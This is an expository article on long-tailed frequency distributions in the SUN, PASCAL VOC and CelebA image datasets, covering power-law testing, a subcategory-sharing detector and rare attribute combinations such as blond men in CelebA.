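# Long tails in standard image datasets (SUN, PASCAL VOC, CelebA) and their effects on learning

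## What a long tail is and what the three datasets contain

A long tail is a frequency distribution in which a few kinds of thing are common and a great many are rare, and the rare kinds together make up a substantial share of the whole. Collections of photographs tend to have long tails, because people, walls and cars appear often while thousands of other objects appear only occasionally. Three public image datasets have become standard cases for studying this pattern: SUN, which shows places and the objects in them; PASCAL VOC, which covers twenty everyday object classes; and CelebA, which contains celebrity faces. A model trained on such a dataset has many examples of the common kinds to learn from and very few of the rare ones. This affects how accurate the model is, which people it makes mistakes about, and how much information about its training images can be recovered from it.

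### A count of objects

Suppose someone labels every object in a stack of street photographs and finds 641 objects of 120 kinds. These numbers are made up, but the shape of the distribution is typical.

| Rank | Kind of object | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | person | 120 |
| 2 | window | 60 |
| 3 | car | 40 |
| 4 | tree | 30 |
| 5 | sign | 24 |
| 6–10 | five more kinds | 77 in all |
| 11–80 | seventy kinds, with 2 to 11 examples each | 250 in all |
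| 81–120 | forty kinds, with 1 example each | 40 in all |

The ten most common kinds form the head of this distribution and account for 351 objects, or 55%. The other 110 kinds form the tail. None of them has more than eleven examples, yet together they supply 290 objects, or 45%. (The cutoff at ten is arbitrary.) Rare cases matter little individually but add up to a large share, which is why Zhu, Anguelov and Ramanan argue in *Capturing long-tail distributions of object subcategories* that nobody building a recognition system can ignore them.

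The table follows a simple rule: the kind at rank $r$ has about $120/r$ examples. A distribution in which the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$ is a Zipf distribution. It is a special case of a power law, in which the frequency at rank $r$ is

$$f_r = \frac{C}{r^{\alpha}}$$

for some constants $C$ and $\alpha$. Zipf's case is $\alpha = 1$. Taking logarithms gives $\log f_r = \log C - \alpha \log r$, so a power law plotted on two logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. Making the plot takes little work. As *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains, one sorts the kinds by frequency, numbers them, and plots the numbers against the frequencies. A second plot, of how many kinds have each given frequency, also comes out straight for a power law. According to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), departures from the law look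 very different in the two plots, so a line that looks straight in one of them is only moderate evidence.

The tail's share of all objects depends on $\alpha$ and on the number of kinds. In a Zipf distribution over $N$ kinds, the top $k$ kinds hold a share of $H_k/H_N$, where $H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$. These sums grow slowly but without limit, so each new rare kind slightly reduces the head's share. With 120 kinds, the top ten hold 55%. With 50,000 kinds, the top ten hold 26% and the top hundred hold 46%. The remaining 49,900 kinds hold 54%, though each accounts for less than one object in a thousand. Under a steeper law with $\alpha = 2$, the top ten of 50,000 kinds would hold about 94%, and ignoring the rest would do little harm.

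Everyday experience seems to roughly follow Zipf's law. In *SUN Database*, Xiao, Ehinger and colleagues (2014) asked seven people, two of them authors, to write down every half hour what sort of place they were in. Over 284 hours they reported 54 different places, and the time spent in each was roughly proportional to one over its rank. The sample is small, but the result suggests that long tails come from the world as well as from the way people assemble datasets.

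### Where a tail can lie

The kinds in the street count were object classes, the labels a program has to predict, such as "bus", "person" and "dog". A tail over classes is the easiest to find because you only have to count labels.

Tails also occur inside a single class. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, which are groups of similar examples. Bird photographs, for instance, include many species, each shown close up, in foliage or against the sky. Zhu and colleagues found that front and side views of buses are both much more common than photographs of articulated buses, which have a joint in the middle. Most people in photographs stand upright, and a few are in various odd poses. A subpopulation need not be something people have a name for. Feldman thinks the grouping depends on how the learning program represents images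 internally, often at a fairly low level.

Attributes create another kind of tail. *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) uses "attributes" to mean everything that varies between pictures of the same class, such as colour, posture, lighting and background. A combination of attributes can be rare even when each of them is common. Many celebrities in CelebA are men and many are blond, but few are blond men.

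Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets*, tried to measure how much this matters. They defined 20 attributes, such as colour and material, with over 300 possible values in total. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to assign every image in twelve datasets one value for each attribute. Images with a common value were generally easier to classify, but a single rare value did not reliably make an image hard. They guess that this is because a rare colour often comes with an ordinary shape. The pattern was clearer when they added up the rarity of all 20 values, with accuracy falling gradually as the combination became rarer. CLIP assigned the attributes instead of people, so its mistakes affect the rarity scores.

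At the far end of the tail are single odd examples. An atypical example is a correctly labelled example from a rare subpopulation, while an outlier is so unusual that learning it helps on practically no future example. The two differ in how often similar examples occur. If one image in 10,000 shows an articulated bus, a training set of 10,000 images will contain about one, and so will every further 10,000 images the program is given. Learning that one picture therefore helps repeatedly. A picture of a bus dressed up as a whale for a carnival may also appear once in the training set, but perhaps nothing like it will appear again. Since each case is a single image, the training set alone doesn't show which is which. Feldman's theory of memorisation rests on this difficulty.

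A common remedy for long tails is to balance the classes so that each has the same number of images. This removes the long tail over classes but leaves the others in place, and no form of balancing makes outliers common. Tang and colleagues gave every class in the annotated dataset MSCOCO-Attribute the same number of images and found that the attributes within the classes were still as long-tailed as one would expect from ordinary photographs. Balancing the attributes as well soon becomes impossible because the number of combinations grows so quickly. Forty yes/no attributes allow $2^{40}$ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and no collection has an image for each. Tang and colleagues therefore approximated a test set with more even attributes by picking from each class the subset of images whose attribute counts varied least.

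### SUN, PASCAL VOC and CelebA

SUN stands for "Scene Understanding". Xiao and colleagues wanted to cover nearly every kind of place that people distinguish when they talk. They began with 70,000 concrete words from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English, and kept those that could replace "place" in a phrase like "I am in a place". They then merged synonyms and separated scenes such as the inside and outside of a church, ending up with 908 scene categories. For each category, they collected colour photographs from web search engines and threw out duplicates and blurry or manipulated pictures. Nine people then removed images that did not fit their category, which left 131,072.

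For research on objects, annotators also outlined and named the objects in many of these pictures. The 2014 count was 326,582 outlined objects in 5,650 categories, and the 19,503 fully annotated images held 16.8 objects each on average. These object annotations are the part of SUN that matters most for long tails. Nobody chose the pictures for their objects, so Xiao and colleagues expect the object counts to be closer to real frequencies than those of datasets built around a list of objects. The counts are still not exact measures of real frequencies, because they depend on whether photographers include an object and which word the annotator uses, and the English search terms tilt the collection towards American and English-speaking settings.

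PASCAL VOC (Visual Object Classes) refers to both a yearly competition, held from 2005 to 2012, and the images used in it. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, describes the two main tasks. In classification, a program decides whether an image contains a dog, for example. In detection, it must also draw a box around every dog. The competition began with four classes and from 2007 used twenty, covering vehicles, animals, household objects and people.

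For the 2007 edition, the PASCAL VOC organizers downloaded 500,000 photographs from Flickr, using a wide range of keywords for each class. Annotators went through 44,269 of them at a single "annotation party" in Leeds, producing a dataset of 9,963 images with 24,640 labelled objects. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a retrospective by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, reports that by 2012 the training and validation sets alone had 11,540 images with 31,561 objects, or 2.7 objects per image, compared with 16.8 in SUN.

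The PASCAL VOC organisers deliberately changed the class frequencies. Randomly chosen Flickr pictures mostly showed parties full of people, and buses and sheep were hard to find, so towards the end of the 2007 session the annotators discarded every image that did not contain one of the scarce classes. Everingham and colleagues warn that the class counts, unlike the sizes and positions of the objects, do not represent Flickr as a whole. Any tail that remains across the twenty classes is there despite this effort to shorten it. Nobody made a comparable effort to balance the images within each class, so the variety of buses or of human poses is closer to what Flickr users photographed.

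Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) at the Chinese University of Hong Kong built CelebA to train a program that predicts facial attributes, which they describe in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. They took celebrity photographs from an existing collection, CelebFaces, and had a professional labelling company mark each one for forty yes/no attributes, such as "smiling", "blond hair", "eyeglasses", "male" and "young". The set has 202,599 images of 10,177 people and over eight million attribute labels. Liu and colleagues used different people for training and testing, so a program cannot score well simply by recognising a face from the training images.

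These labels should be used with some caution. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two people independently label 1,000 faces for all forty attributes. The two agreed at least 95% of the time on only twelve attributes. On high cheekbones, pointy noses and oval faces, they agreed about half the time, no better than chance. They disagreed on 23 faces for "male" and 101 for "blond hair". The published labels are often wrong even for attributes people can agree on. Of 500 faces labeled bald, 43% were not, while 0.4% of 972 faces labeled not bald were bald. Such errors do the most damage to rare attributes, because a program has only the few images labeled with the attribute to learn from.

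### Training, testing and the average

A program of this kind, called a model, learns from a training set of examples with their correct answers. Its makers then measure its performance on a test set of examples that were not used in training. PASCAL VOC shows why the two sets should be kept separate. In 2005 the organisers released the test answers, and some participants tried many settings on the test images and reported only the best result. In later editions the organisers withheld the answers until the competition was over.

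The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on its training set and its accuracy on the test set. It can be very large. Feldman notes that neural networks typically reach 95–100% accuracy on their training images, even on problems where their test accuracy is between 50% and 80%.

Test accuracy is an average, so it can be high even when a model fails on the tail. A test set collected in the same way as the training set has the same tail, and each kind of example counts in proportion to how common it is. If 950 of 1,000 test images show common kinds and 50 show rare ones, a model that gets every common image right and every rare one wrong scores 95%. Everingham and colleagues rejected plain accuracy for PASCAL VOC partly because the classes were so uneven, and scored each of the twenty classes separately. Separate scores expose failure on a rare class but not on rare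 kinds within a class, so a detector with a respectable score for buses may still miss most articulated buses.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks on CelebA to tell whether a celebrity is blond. The error rate was 5.3% overall, 2.4% for men and 7.2% for women. But the networks failed to recognise 63% of the blond men, compared with 19% of the blond women. So few men in the set are blond that a network could answer "not blond" for every man and still have a low error rate for men overall.

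## Counting rare classes and rare appearances in SUN and PASCAL VOC

People who cite SUN and PASCAL VOC as long-tailed datasets usually rely on a few plots that Zhu and colleagues published in 2014. Zhu's team counted the examples of each object class in SUN to show a long tail across classes. To show a long tail within a class, they counted how often each combination of visible parts occurs for buses and people in PASCAL VOC. Later papers often cite SUN as evidence of both, but you can't tell from the number of windows in SUN how many rare kinds of window it contains.

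The SUN plot ranks about a thousand classes from most to least common. Windows and people are near the beginning, ropes and spoons further along, and coffins and ziggurats near the end. On logarithmic axes the counts lie close to a straight line, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign of a power law. They treat the long tail over classes as well known and credit it to *Learning to Share Visual Appearance for Multiclass Object Detection* (Salakhutdinov, Torralba and Tenenbaum, 2011), which presents detectors for rare classes that use information from similar common ones.

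Xiao and colleagues' own count of SUN's objects roughly follows Zipf's law. The database has 12,839 chairs and one xylophone. Objects vary in frequency partly because some belong in many kinds of places. Walls appear in 330 of SUN's scene categories, whereas soccer goals and X-ray machines appear only in particular ones.

The xylophone count suggests that the law fits rare categories loosely. If SUN's object counts followed it exactly, the most common category would have about 35,000 examples and the rarest would have six.

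To measure the tail within a class, Zhu and colleagues used existing keypoint annotations on PASCAL VOC objects. Keypoints are fixed landmarks, such as a person's elbows and knees, and usually some are hidden because the object faces away, something blocks it, or the edge of the picture cuts it off. Zhu and colleagues counted how many objects showed each combination of visible keypoints. They found about 60 combinations for buses and about 1,000 for people. In both classes, a few combinations are common and most occur only a handful of times.

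### How much a straight line proves

Several distributions other than power laws look nearly straight on logarithmic axes. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 numbers each from a power law, an exponential distribution and a log-normal distribution (in which the logarithms of the numbers follow a bell curve), and all three samples looked roughly straight.

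They propose a statistical test instead. It asks what fraction of kinds have a given frequency, rather than how frequent the kind at a given rank is. The two descriptions are equivalent. If the frequency at rank $r$ is $C/r^{\alpha}$, then the number of kinds with a frequency of at least $x$ is $(C/x)^{1/\alpha}$, and the fraction of kinds with frequency close to $x$ is proportional to

$$x^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta = 1 + \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

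Zipf's law, with $\alpha = 1$, corresponds to $\beta = 2$.

The test begins by fitting the power law. Real counts usually follow one only above some minimum frequency $x_{\min}$, so one sets aside all the rarer kinds. If $n$ kinds remain, with frequencies $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a good estimate of the exponent is

$$\hat\beta \approx 1 + n \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{x_i}{x_{\min} - \frac12} \right]^{-1}.$$

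To choose $x_{\min}$, one tries many values and keeps the one that gives the smallest $D$, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the fitted law. This works better than fitting a line to a log-log plot. For 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with exponent 2.5, a line fitted to the histogram gave an exponent of 1.5. A line fitted to a rank plot, the kind used for SUN, came closer at 2.57, but the regression's estimated uncertainty was 0.006, less than a tenth of the actual error.

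To check whether the fit is plausible, one generates many artificial datasets from the fitted law (about 2,500 for a $p$-value accurate to two decimal places), fits a power law to each one, and calculates the resulting $D$. The $p$-value is the fraction of artificial datasets that fit worse than the real one. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if $p$ is 0.1 or less.

Data that pass this check may fit another distribution just as well, so the last step is a likelihood ratio test. It compares how probable the data are under the power law and under an alternative such as the log-normal. If the ratio is close to one, the test can't show which distribution fits better.

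Clauset and colleagues applied the test to 24 datasets that people had described as power laws, from earthquakes to surnames. Seven failed. Among the 17 that passed, they found the power law convincing for only one, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. The log-normal was especially hard to rule out as an alternative.

Zhu and colleagues fitted a line to the SUN counts but did not run this kind of test. Of the 24 datasets, the one most similar to SUN is a survey of wild birds in North America, which also counts how often each of several hundred kinds turned up. The bird counts passed the test with $p = 0.55$, but the log-normal fitted them about equally well. I expect much the same for SUN, though only running the test could confirm this.

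Even a clear pass would reveal little about rare classes. Clauset and colleagues use "tail" to mean the largest numbers, which in a count of classes belong to the common ones. The bird fit covers only the 66 most common species, each with at least 6,679 sightings, and leaves out the other 525. The *Moby Dick* fit covers about 3,000 words and leaves out almost 16,000 rarer ones. A test on SUN would likewise mostly cover common classes such as windows and chairs, not rare ones such as coffins. There are probably too few bus patterns to test at all, since with 100 numbers the average $p$-value stayed above 0.1 for all three artificial distributions.

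One can tell whether SUN has a long tail in the ordinary sense by adding up the objects in its rare classes, without knowing the exact law the counts follow. The exact law matters more for extrapolation, such as guessing how many new classes would appear if SUN grew tenfold, because two curves that agree over the observed range can give very different answers beyond it. Feldman cites these counts in support of the theory of memorisation, which requires only that a substantial share of the data come from very rare subpopulations. Many distributions besides power laws have that property.

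### What the counts depend on

Keypoint patterns have their own weakness, because the number of possible patterns can by itself produce a long tail. An object with 20 keypoints has $2^{20}$ possible patterns, about a million. Suppose each keypoint is out of view 10% of the time, independently of the others. Among 1,000 such objects, the expected counts are as follows.

| Keypoints out of view | Possible patterns | Objects per pattern | Objects in all |
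|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 122 | 122 |
| 1 | 20 | 13.5 | 270 |
| 2 | 190 | 1.5 | 285 |
| 3 or more | over a million | under 0.2 | 323 |

One pattern is very common, twenty are fairly common, and about a third of the objects have patterns that will mostly occur once. Yet objects in this imaginary world are unusual only by coincidence. Something similar may happen with pixels. *Thermodynamics of natural images* reports that pixel patterns in small patches of photographs also follow Zipf's law, though we wouldn't normally call each pattern a kind of thing.

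In real photographs, keypoints aren't hidden independently of one another. One whole side of a bus goes out of view at once, so front views and side views each produce a common pattern, which is presumably why buses have only about 60 patterns. The long tail for buses therefore seems to reflect real differences in viewpoint. The thousand patterns for people are harder to interpret. A person standing upright and a person doing a handstand have the same pattern if all their keypoints are visible, while two nearly identical photographs have different patterns if a bag covers one knee in only one of them. The length of the tail also depends on how many keypoints the annotators chose to mark.

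Class counts also depend on the collectors' choices. The frequencies of places in the diaries that Xiao and colleagues collected roughly fit Zipf's law, but the number of SUN images per scene category is distributed quite differently, even though the categories cover the same places. Search engines return an image only if somebody took the picture, put it online and labelled it with the right word, and people rarely label a photograph "airplane cabin". The image counts are still very uneven. The largest scene category has 2,360 images, and 202 of the 908 categories have fewer than 22.

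The PASCAL VOC organisers sought out scarce classes, which shortened the tail over classes but did not remove it. In *Factors in Finetuning Deep Model for Object Detection with Long-tail Distribution*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2016) plotted the class sizes and found that people far outnumber sheep and most other classes. But with only twenty classes, there is little room for many rare ones to add up to a large share of the examples.

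The number of rare classes in a dataset depends as much on the list of labels as on the choice of photographs. *A Benchmark of Long-tailed Instance Segmentation with Noisy Labels* (2022) describes two datasets, MS COCO and LVIS, that contain the same images. Annotators labelled 80 classes in MS COCO and 1,203 in LVIS. LVIS has hundreds of rare classes, while the same rare objects mostly go unlabelled in MS COCO. According to *LVIS* (2019), collecting more data doesn't eliminate rare classes, because annotating more images uncovers new ones.

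### A detector for rare appearances

Zhu and colleagues also found evidence of a tail within classes without relying on keypoints. They built a detector that automatically sorts a class's training examples into subcategories, and looked at the sizes of the resulting groups.

Most detectors of the time worked by matching templates. A program divides an image into small cells and records the directions of the edges in each. It then slides a template, which is a list of weights $w$, across the image. If $x$ is the list of numbers describing the part of the image under the template, the score is $w \cdot x$, and a high score means a likely match. Zhu and colleagues used deformable part models, templates whose parts can shift slightly relative to one another. One template can't match both the front and the side of a bus, so a detector has a set $M$ of them and takes the best score:

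$$f(x) = \max_{m \in M} \; w_m \cdot x.$$

To obtain several templates, researchers usually divided the training examples into groups and trained one template on each. This approach handles rare appearances badly. Common clustering methods such as k-means tend to make groups of similar size, so articulated buses end up in a group with other buses. If they get their own group, it has too few examples to train a good template.

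Zhu and colleagues proceeded as follows.

1. They trained one template for each training example, using that single example as the positive case and image regions without the object as negatives. For cars, templates of this kind reached an average precision of 25%. Many had picked up accidental details, such as a tree in front of the car.
2. They scored all the training examples of the class with each template and retrained the template on the $n$ examples with the highest scores. A detail that belongs to one photograph, such as the tree, fades because the other examples lack it. With $n = 50$, the average precision for cars rose to 42%.
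3. They repeated the scoring and retraining six times, although the groups had usually settled after three rounds.
4. They did all this for six values of $n$, namely 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600, because a common appearance can make use of many examples and a rare one has few that resemble it. A class with 1,000 training examples therefore yields 6,000 candidate templates.
5. They chose 50 of the candidates greedily. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the template that most improved the average precision on a separate set of validation images.

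Average precision is the usual score for detectors. Precision is the share of a detector's reported objects that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects it finds. Lowering the threshold for reporting an object raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall, and mean average precision is the average of this score over the classes.

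Steps 2 and 3 amount to minimising a single function. Let $z_{im}$ be 1 if template $m$ uses positive example $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $Z$ be the table of all these values. The function is

$$L(w, Z) = \sum_{m \in M} \Big[ \tfrac12 \lVert w_m \rVert^2 + C \sum_{i \in \text{pos}} z_{im} \max(0,\, 1 - w_m \cdot x_i) + C \sum_{i \in \text{neg}} \max(0,\, 1 + w_m \cdot x_i) \Big].$$

The first term keeps the weights small. The second penalises a template if one of its own examples scores below 1, and the third penalises it if a negative example scores above −1. The constant $C$ sets how much these errors count relative to the size of the weights. Apart from $Z$, this is the standard objective of a support vector machine, a method for finding weights that separate two sets of examples.

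The standard method requires $\sum_m z_{im} = 1$, so each example belongs to exactly one template. Zhu and colleagues changed the constraint on $Z$ to $\sum_i z_{im} = n_m$, so each template has a fixed number of examples and an example can belong to any number of templates. A bus photographed at an angle can then help train both the front-view and side-view templates. With the weights held fixed, the best $Z$ gives each template its $n_m$ highest-scoring examples. With $Z$ held fixed, finding the weights is an ordinary support vector machine problem. Each step lowers $L$ or leaves it unchanged, so the procedure reaches a local minimum, though not necessarily the best one. Because no template's examples depend on another's, the candidates can all be trained in parallel.

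For both buses and people, a few of the selected subcategories were large and accounted for most of the correct detections on test images, while many were small. The bus subcategories corresponded to viewpoints, and the person subcategories corresponded to poses, to which parts of the body the picture cuts off, and to activities such as riding a horse or bicycle. Zhu and colleagues stress that nothing in their method requires a long tail. They see it as a property of the visual world that emerges when one groups examples in whatever way gives the best recognition.

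This is useful support for the keypoint counts because the groups are based on appearance, but it is weaker as a measurement of the tail. The method allows only six group sizes, and the smallest is 50. If a dataset has ten articulated buses, a template for them must include at least 40 other buses, so the group sizes can't show how rare the rarest appearances are. Greedy selection also favors an order from common to rare, because templates for common appearances improve average precision the most and so tend to be chosen first.

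### Results on PASCAL VOC

On the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, the 50 templates reached a mean average precision of 35.7%. The best released detector reached 32.5%, and Zhu and colleagues' own implementation with six templates and no sharing reached 28.1%. On eight "hard" classes with varied appearances (bird, cat, dog, sheep, plant, table, sofa and chair), they report a rise from 12% to 25% over their own baseline. The table averages their published scores for each class, which puts the 25% figure nearer 24%.

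| Average precision (%) | Own baseline, 6 templates | Best released detector | 50 shared templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 classes | 28.1 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| 8 hard classes | 12.3 | 19.8 | 23.6 |
| 12 other classes | 38.5 | 41.1 | 43.8 |
| Bus | 46.5 | 51.3 | 58.3 |
| Cat | 12.8 | 17.9 | 27.4 |
| Bird | 9.4 | 10.7 | 10.1 |

The doubling on hard classes depends a good deal on the baseline. Against the best released detector, the gain is about four points on the hard classes and three on the others, a much smaller contrast. Zhu and colleagues also chose the hard classes partly because their baseline did badly on them, assuming that a low score is a sign of a long tail. Birds are a counterexample to any simple version of this assumption, since they vary enormously in appearance but 50 templates barely helped.

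Zhu and colleagues trained 50 templates in the standard way, with each example in only one group, and got an average precision of 7% on the hard classes, worse than the 12% they got with six templates. One possible reason is that the standard method had started from a poor grouping and got stuck there. To test this, they started the standard method from their own 50 finished templates, which share examples and scored 25%, and let it regroup the examples without sharing. The score fell to 13%. The better start therefore added about six points, and sharing added about twelve.

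This result is good evidence that scarcity is an obstacle in PASCAL VOC. More templates should represent more kinds of appearance, but they help only if each has enough examples to learn from. A few templates were enough for cars, whereas the score for cats was still rising at 50 templates. Zhu and colleagues concluded that a lack of rare training examples now limited their detector, and they suggested that collecting unfamiliar examples might be more useful than simply collecting more data.

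Neural networks have since replaced such templates, and uneven class counts can affect them more. Ouyang and colleagues point out that older detectors described images with fixed features, which class frequencies couldn't affect. A neural network learns its features from the training images, so the common classes influence those features most.

### Tails in other datasets

Researchers most often compare datasets by their imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (October 2026) still describes its benchmarks this way. *A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* (2024) also lists the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is zero when all classes are the same size and approaches one when a single class has nearly all the examples.

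The imbalance ratio is limited because it depends on only two classes. In *Use Your Head*, Perrett, Sinha and colleagues (2023) suggest also reporting the share of classes that have 20 or fewer training examples, and the share of classes, counting from the largest, that together hold half the data. To test whether these matter, they made four versions of a video dataset, all with about 50,400 training clips and an imbalance ratio of 500. As the share of small classes grew and the head shrank, accuracy on rare classes and overall accuracy fell by up to 9%, while accuracy on the head improved.

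Their figures for existing datasets show that a higher imbalance ratio doesn't always mean a greater shortage of examples. The video dataset YouTube-8M has a ratio of 6,409, but its smallest class has 123 videos, so a program has plenty to learn from in every class. iNaturalist 2018, a dataset of photographs of plants and animals in the wild, has a ratio of only 500, but 40% of its classes have 20 or fewer images.

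| Dataset | Classes | Largest and smallest class | Imbalance ratio | Classes with 20 or fewer images | Classes that hold half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 1,000 and 2 | 500 | 40% | 7% |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 1,280 and 5 | 256 | 14% | 16% |
| Places-LT | 365 | 4,980 and 5 | 996 | 19% | 8% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | 500 and 5 | 100 | 30% | 15% |

The long tail in iNaturalist occurs naturally, but researchers made the datasets labelled "LT" (for "long-tailed") by removing images from larger, more even collections. *Long-Tailed Recognition by Mutual Information Maximization between Latent Features and Ground-Truth Labels* (2023) explains that they drew ImageNet-LT's class sizes from a Pareto distribution, which is a power law, and ended up with 115,800 images. These datasets are convenient for testing methods, but they aren't evidence that photographs naturally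 have long tails. PASCAL VOC also has an artificial version, VOC-LT, which *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) lists as a long-tailed sample of the 2012 edition.

LVIS is closer to SUN, because annotators labelled whatever objects they found in its pictures. According to *MosaicFusion* (2023), 337 of the 1,203 classes (28%) appear in ten or fewer of LVIS's 100,000 training images, 461 appear in 11 to 100, and 405 appear in more than 100. *A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* reports an imbalance ratio of 26,148 for a version with 1,230 classes, of which 454 were rare. That is over fifty times the ratio for iNaturalist, although the share of rare classes is of the same order.

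Detection datasets with fewer classes are also dominated by a few common ones. Ouyang and colleagues examined part of the ImageNet detection data and found that 20 of its 200 classes accounted for 59.5% of the labelled objects. The data they examined included 6,007 labelled people and 16 labelled hamsters.

The most extreme case is MegaScenes, a dataset of Internet photographs used to build 3D models of landmarks and other sites. *Long-Tail Internet Photo Reconstruction* (Li, Xiangli and colleagues, 2026) reports that for 6,985 places, software could match more than 50 photographs with one another and work out where the camera had been. For another 418,056 places, or 98% of the total, it could do this with fewer than 50. Places such as the Colosseum have pictures from many angles, while most sites have only a handful. These counts somewhat exaggerate how rare the photographs are, because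 they include only those the software could match. A place with plenty of pictures still falls in the tail if they overlap too little.

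## Rare attributes and rare combinations of attributes in CelebA

Every image in CelebA shows a face, and annotators answered the same forty yes/no questions about each one. The dataset therefore has no object classes to rank, but a long tail could appear in how often the answer to each question is yes, how many images each celebrity has, or how often particular answers occur together.

### Single attributes and single people

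*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a network's internal representation of an image, lists how many of CelebA's 162,770 training images have each attribute. Here are the counts for eleven of the forty attributes.

| Attribute | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No beard | 135,779 | 83.4% |
| Young | 126,788 | 77.9% |
| Smiling | 78,080 | 48.0% |
| Male | 68,261 | 41.9% |
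| Wavy hair | 51,982 | 31.9% |
| Blond hair | 24,267 | 14.9% |
| Eyeglasses | 10,521 | 6.5% |
| Wearing hat | 8,039 | 4.9% |
| Gray hair | 6,896 | 4.2% |
| Mustache | 6,642 | 4.1% |
| Bald | 3,713 | 2.3% |

Hooker and colleagues present CelebA as typical of natural image datasets, whose attributes they describe as long-tailed. They support this with a chart of group sizes in CelebA and citations of Zhu, whose counts don't cover face attributes, and Feldman, who relies on Zhu's counts. Tang and colleagues provide better evidence for the general claim, since they found that attributes in MSCOCO-Attribute are long-tailed.

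CelebA's attribute frequencies are clearly unequal, but the tail over single attributes is short. Fourteen attributes each appear in fewer than 10% of the training images, and together they supply only about 8% of all the "yes" labels. The middle of the ranking is also much fuller than Zipf's law would predict. Wavy hair, the tenth most common attribute, has 51,982 images, while Zipf's law would give it about 13,600. The ranking also depends on how the questions are worded. "No beard" comes first at 83%, but "beard" would have come in the middle at 17%. Regardless of wording, the average split between the more common answer and the rarer one is about 80% to 20%, according to *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh, 2023).

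The number of images per celebrity is not long-tailed. The average is 19.9, and *MOON* (2016), a paper on facial attribute recognition, describes the dataset as batches of 20 images per person. *Class Attribute Inference Attacks* (2023) selected 500 celebrities with at least 30 images each, and none had more than 36. These 500, 5% of the celebrities, have 7.5% of the images. In a Zipf distribution, the top 500 would have 69%. If 36 is close to the maximum for the whole dataset, celebrities with only one or two images account for at most about 5% of the images.

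### Blond men

The best-known rare group in CelebA is defined by hair colour and gender. *ExMap* (2024), which proposes a way to make classifiers more reliable on small groups, gives the training counts for these two attributes. The last column shows the shares expected if they were independent.

| Group | Training images | Share | Share if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% | 49.4% |
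| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% | 35.7% |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 8.7% |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.85% | 6.3% |

In CelebA, 14.9% of the images show blond people and 41.9% show men. If these attributes were independent, 6.3% of the images, or about 10,200, would show blond men. The actual number is about a seventh of that. Among women, 24% are blond, compared with only 2% of men. "Women" here means images without the label "male", which records how a person looked to an annotator.

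There are even fewer individual blond men. If each man had twenty pictures and was blond in all of them, about 70 men would fill the group. The number would be higher if some men were blond in only some of their pictures.

### How common attributes make rare combinations

Seventeen independent attributes, each present in half of the images, would make every combination rare, because their 131,072 equally likely combinations would have an average of about 1.2 training images each. When attributes are less common, it takes fewer of them to make a combination rare. About 12% of the men in CelebA wear eyeglasses, so if blond men wear them at the same rate, about 170 images would show blond men with glasses. If 5% of those men also wore a hat, about eight images would remain, and if half of the men in those eight were smiling, about four would.

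CelebA's attributes are far from independent. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, calculated the correlation between every pair of the 39 attributes other than "attractive". Wearing lipstick has a correlation of 0.80 with heavy makeup and −0.79 with "male". When they grouped attributes that tend to occur together, blond hair was in a group with makeup, jewellery, youth and smiling, and "male" was in another with facial hair, baldness, gray hair and neckties.

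Correlations of this kind concentrate the images in a few typical kinds of face, which shortens the tail, but they also make unusual combinations much rarer. *SwordBench* reports that 98.7% of blond people have no beard, which leaves about 315 images of blond people with beards, compared with about 4,000 if the two attributes were independent. It also reports that 99.76% of people wearing neckties are men, so fewer than 30 training images show a woman in a necktie. Such gaps affect even studies of pairs of attributes. For *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022), a study of how models exaggerate associations in their training data, the researchers wanted attributes that occurred more than 500 times with each of black, blond and brown hair. Their final list of 23 attributes does not include mustaches, goatees or sideburns. If mustaches and hair colour were independent, about 990 blond people in the training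 set would have mustaches.

Combinations of all forty CelebA attributes almost certainly have a long tail. As with the keypoint patterns in PASCAL VOC, though, part of that tail exists simply because so many combinations are possible. A smiling man with bushy eyebrows, a hat and a pointy nose may be the only person in the dataset with that combination, even if he isn't an unusual sort of person.

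### Long tail or correlated attributes

"Correlated attributes" is the better description for blond men. The table above has three large groups and one small one, blond men, with less than 1% of the images. Neither blond hair nor being male is rare, and most of the shortage comes from the association between them. The group is small only relative to the others, since its 1,387 images would make it the largest class in ImageNet-LT.

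Researchers usually describe this example as a spurious correlation, an association in the training data that helps a model predict the label but is unrelated to the label's meaning. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) explains that models learn to treat "male" as a sign of "not blond" because blond men are so scarce. This shortcut is right for 98% of the men, whereas treating "female" as a sign of "blond" would be wrong for 76% of the women.

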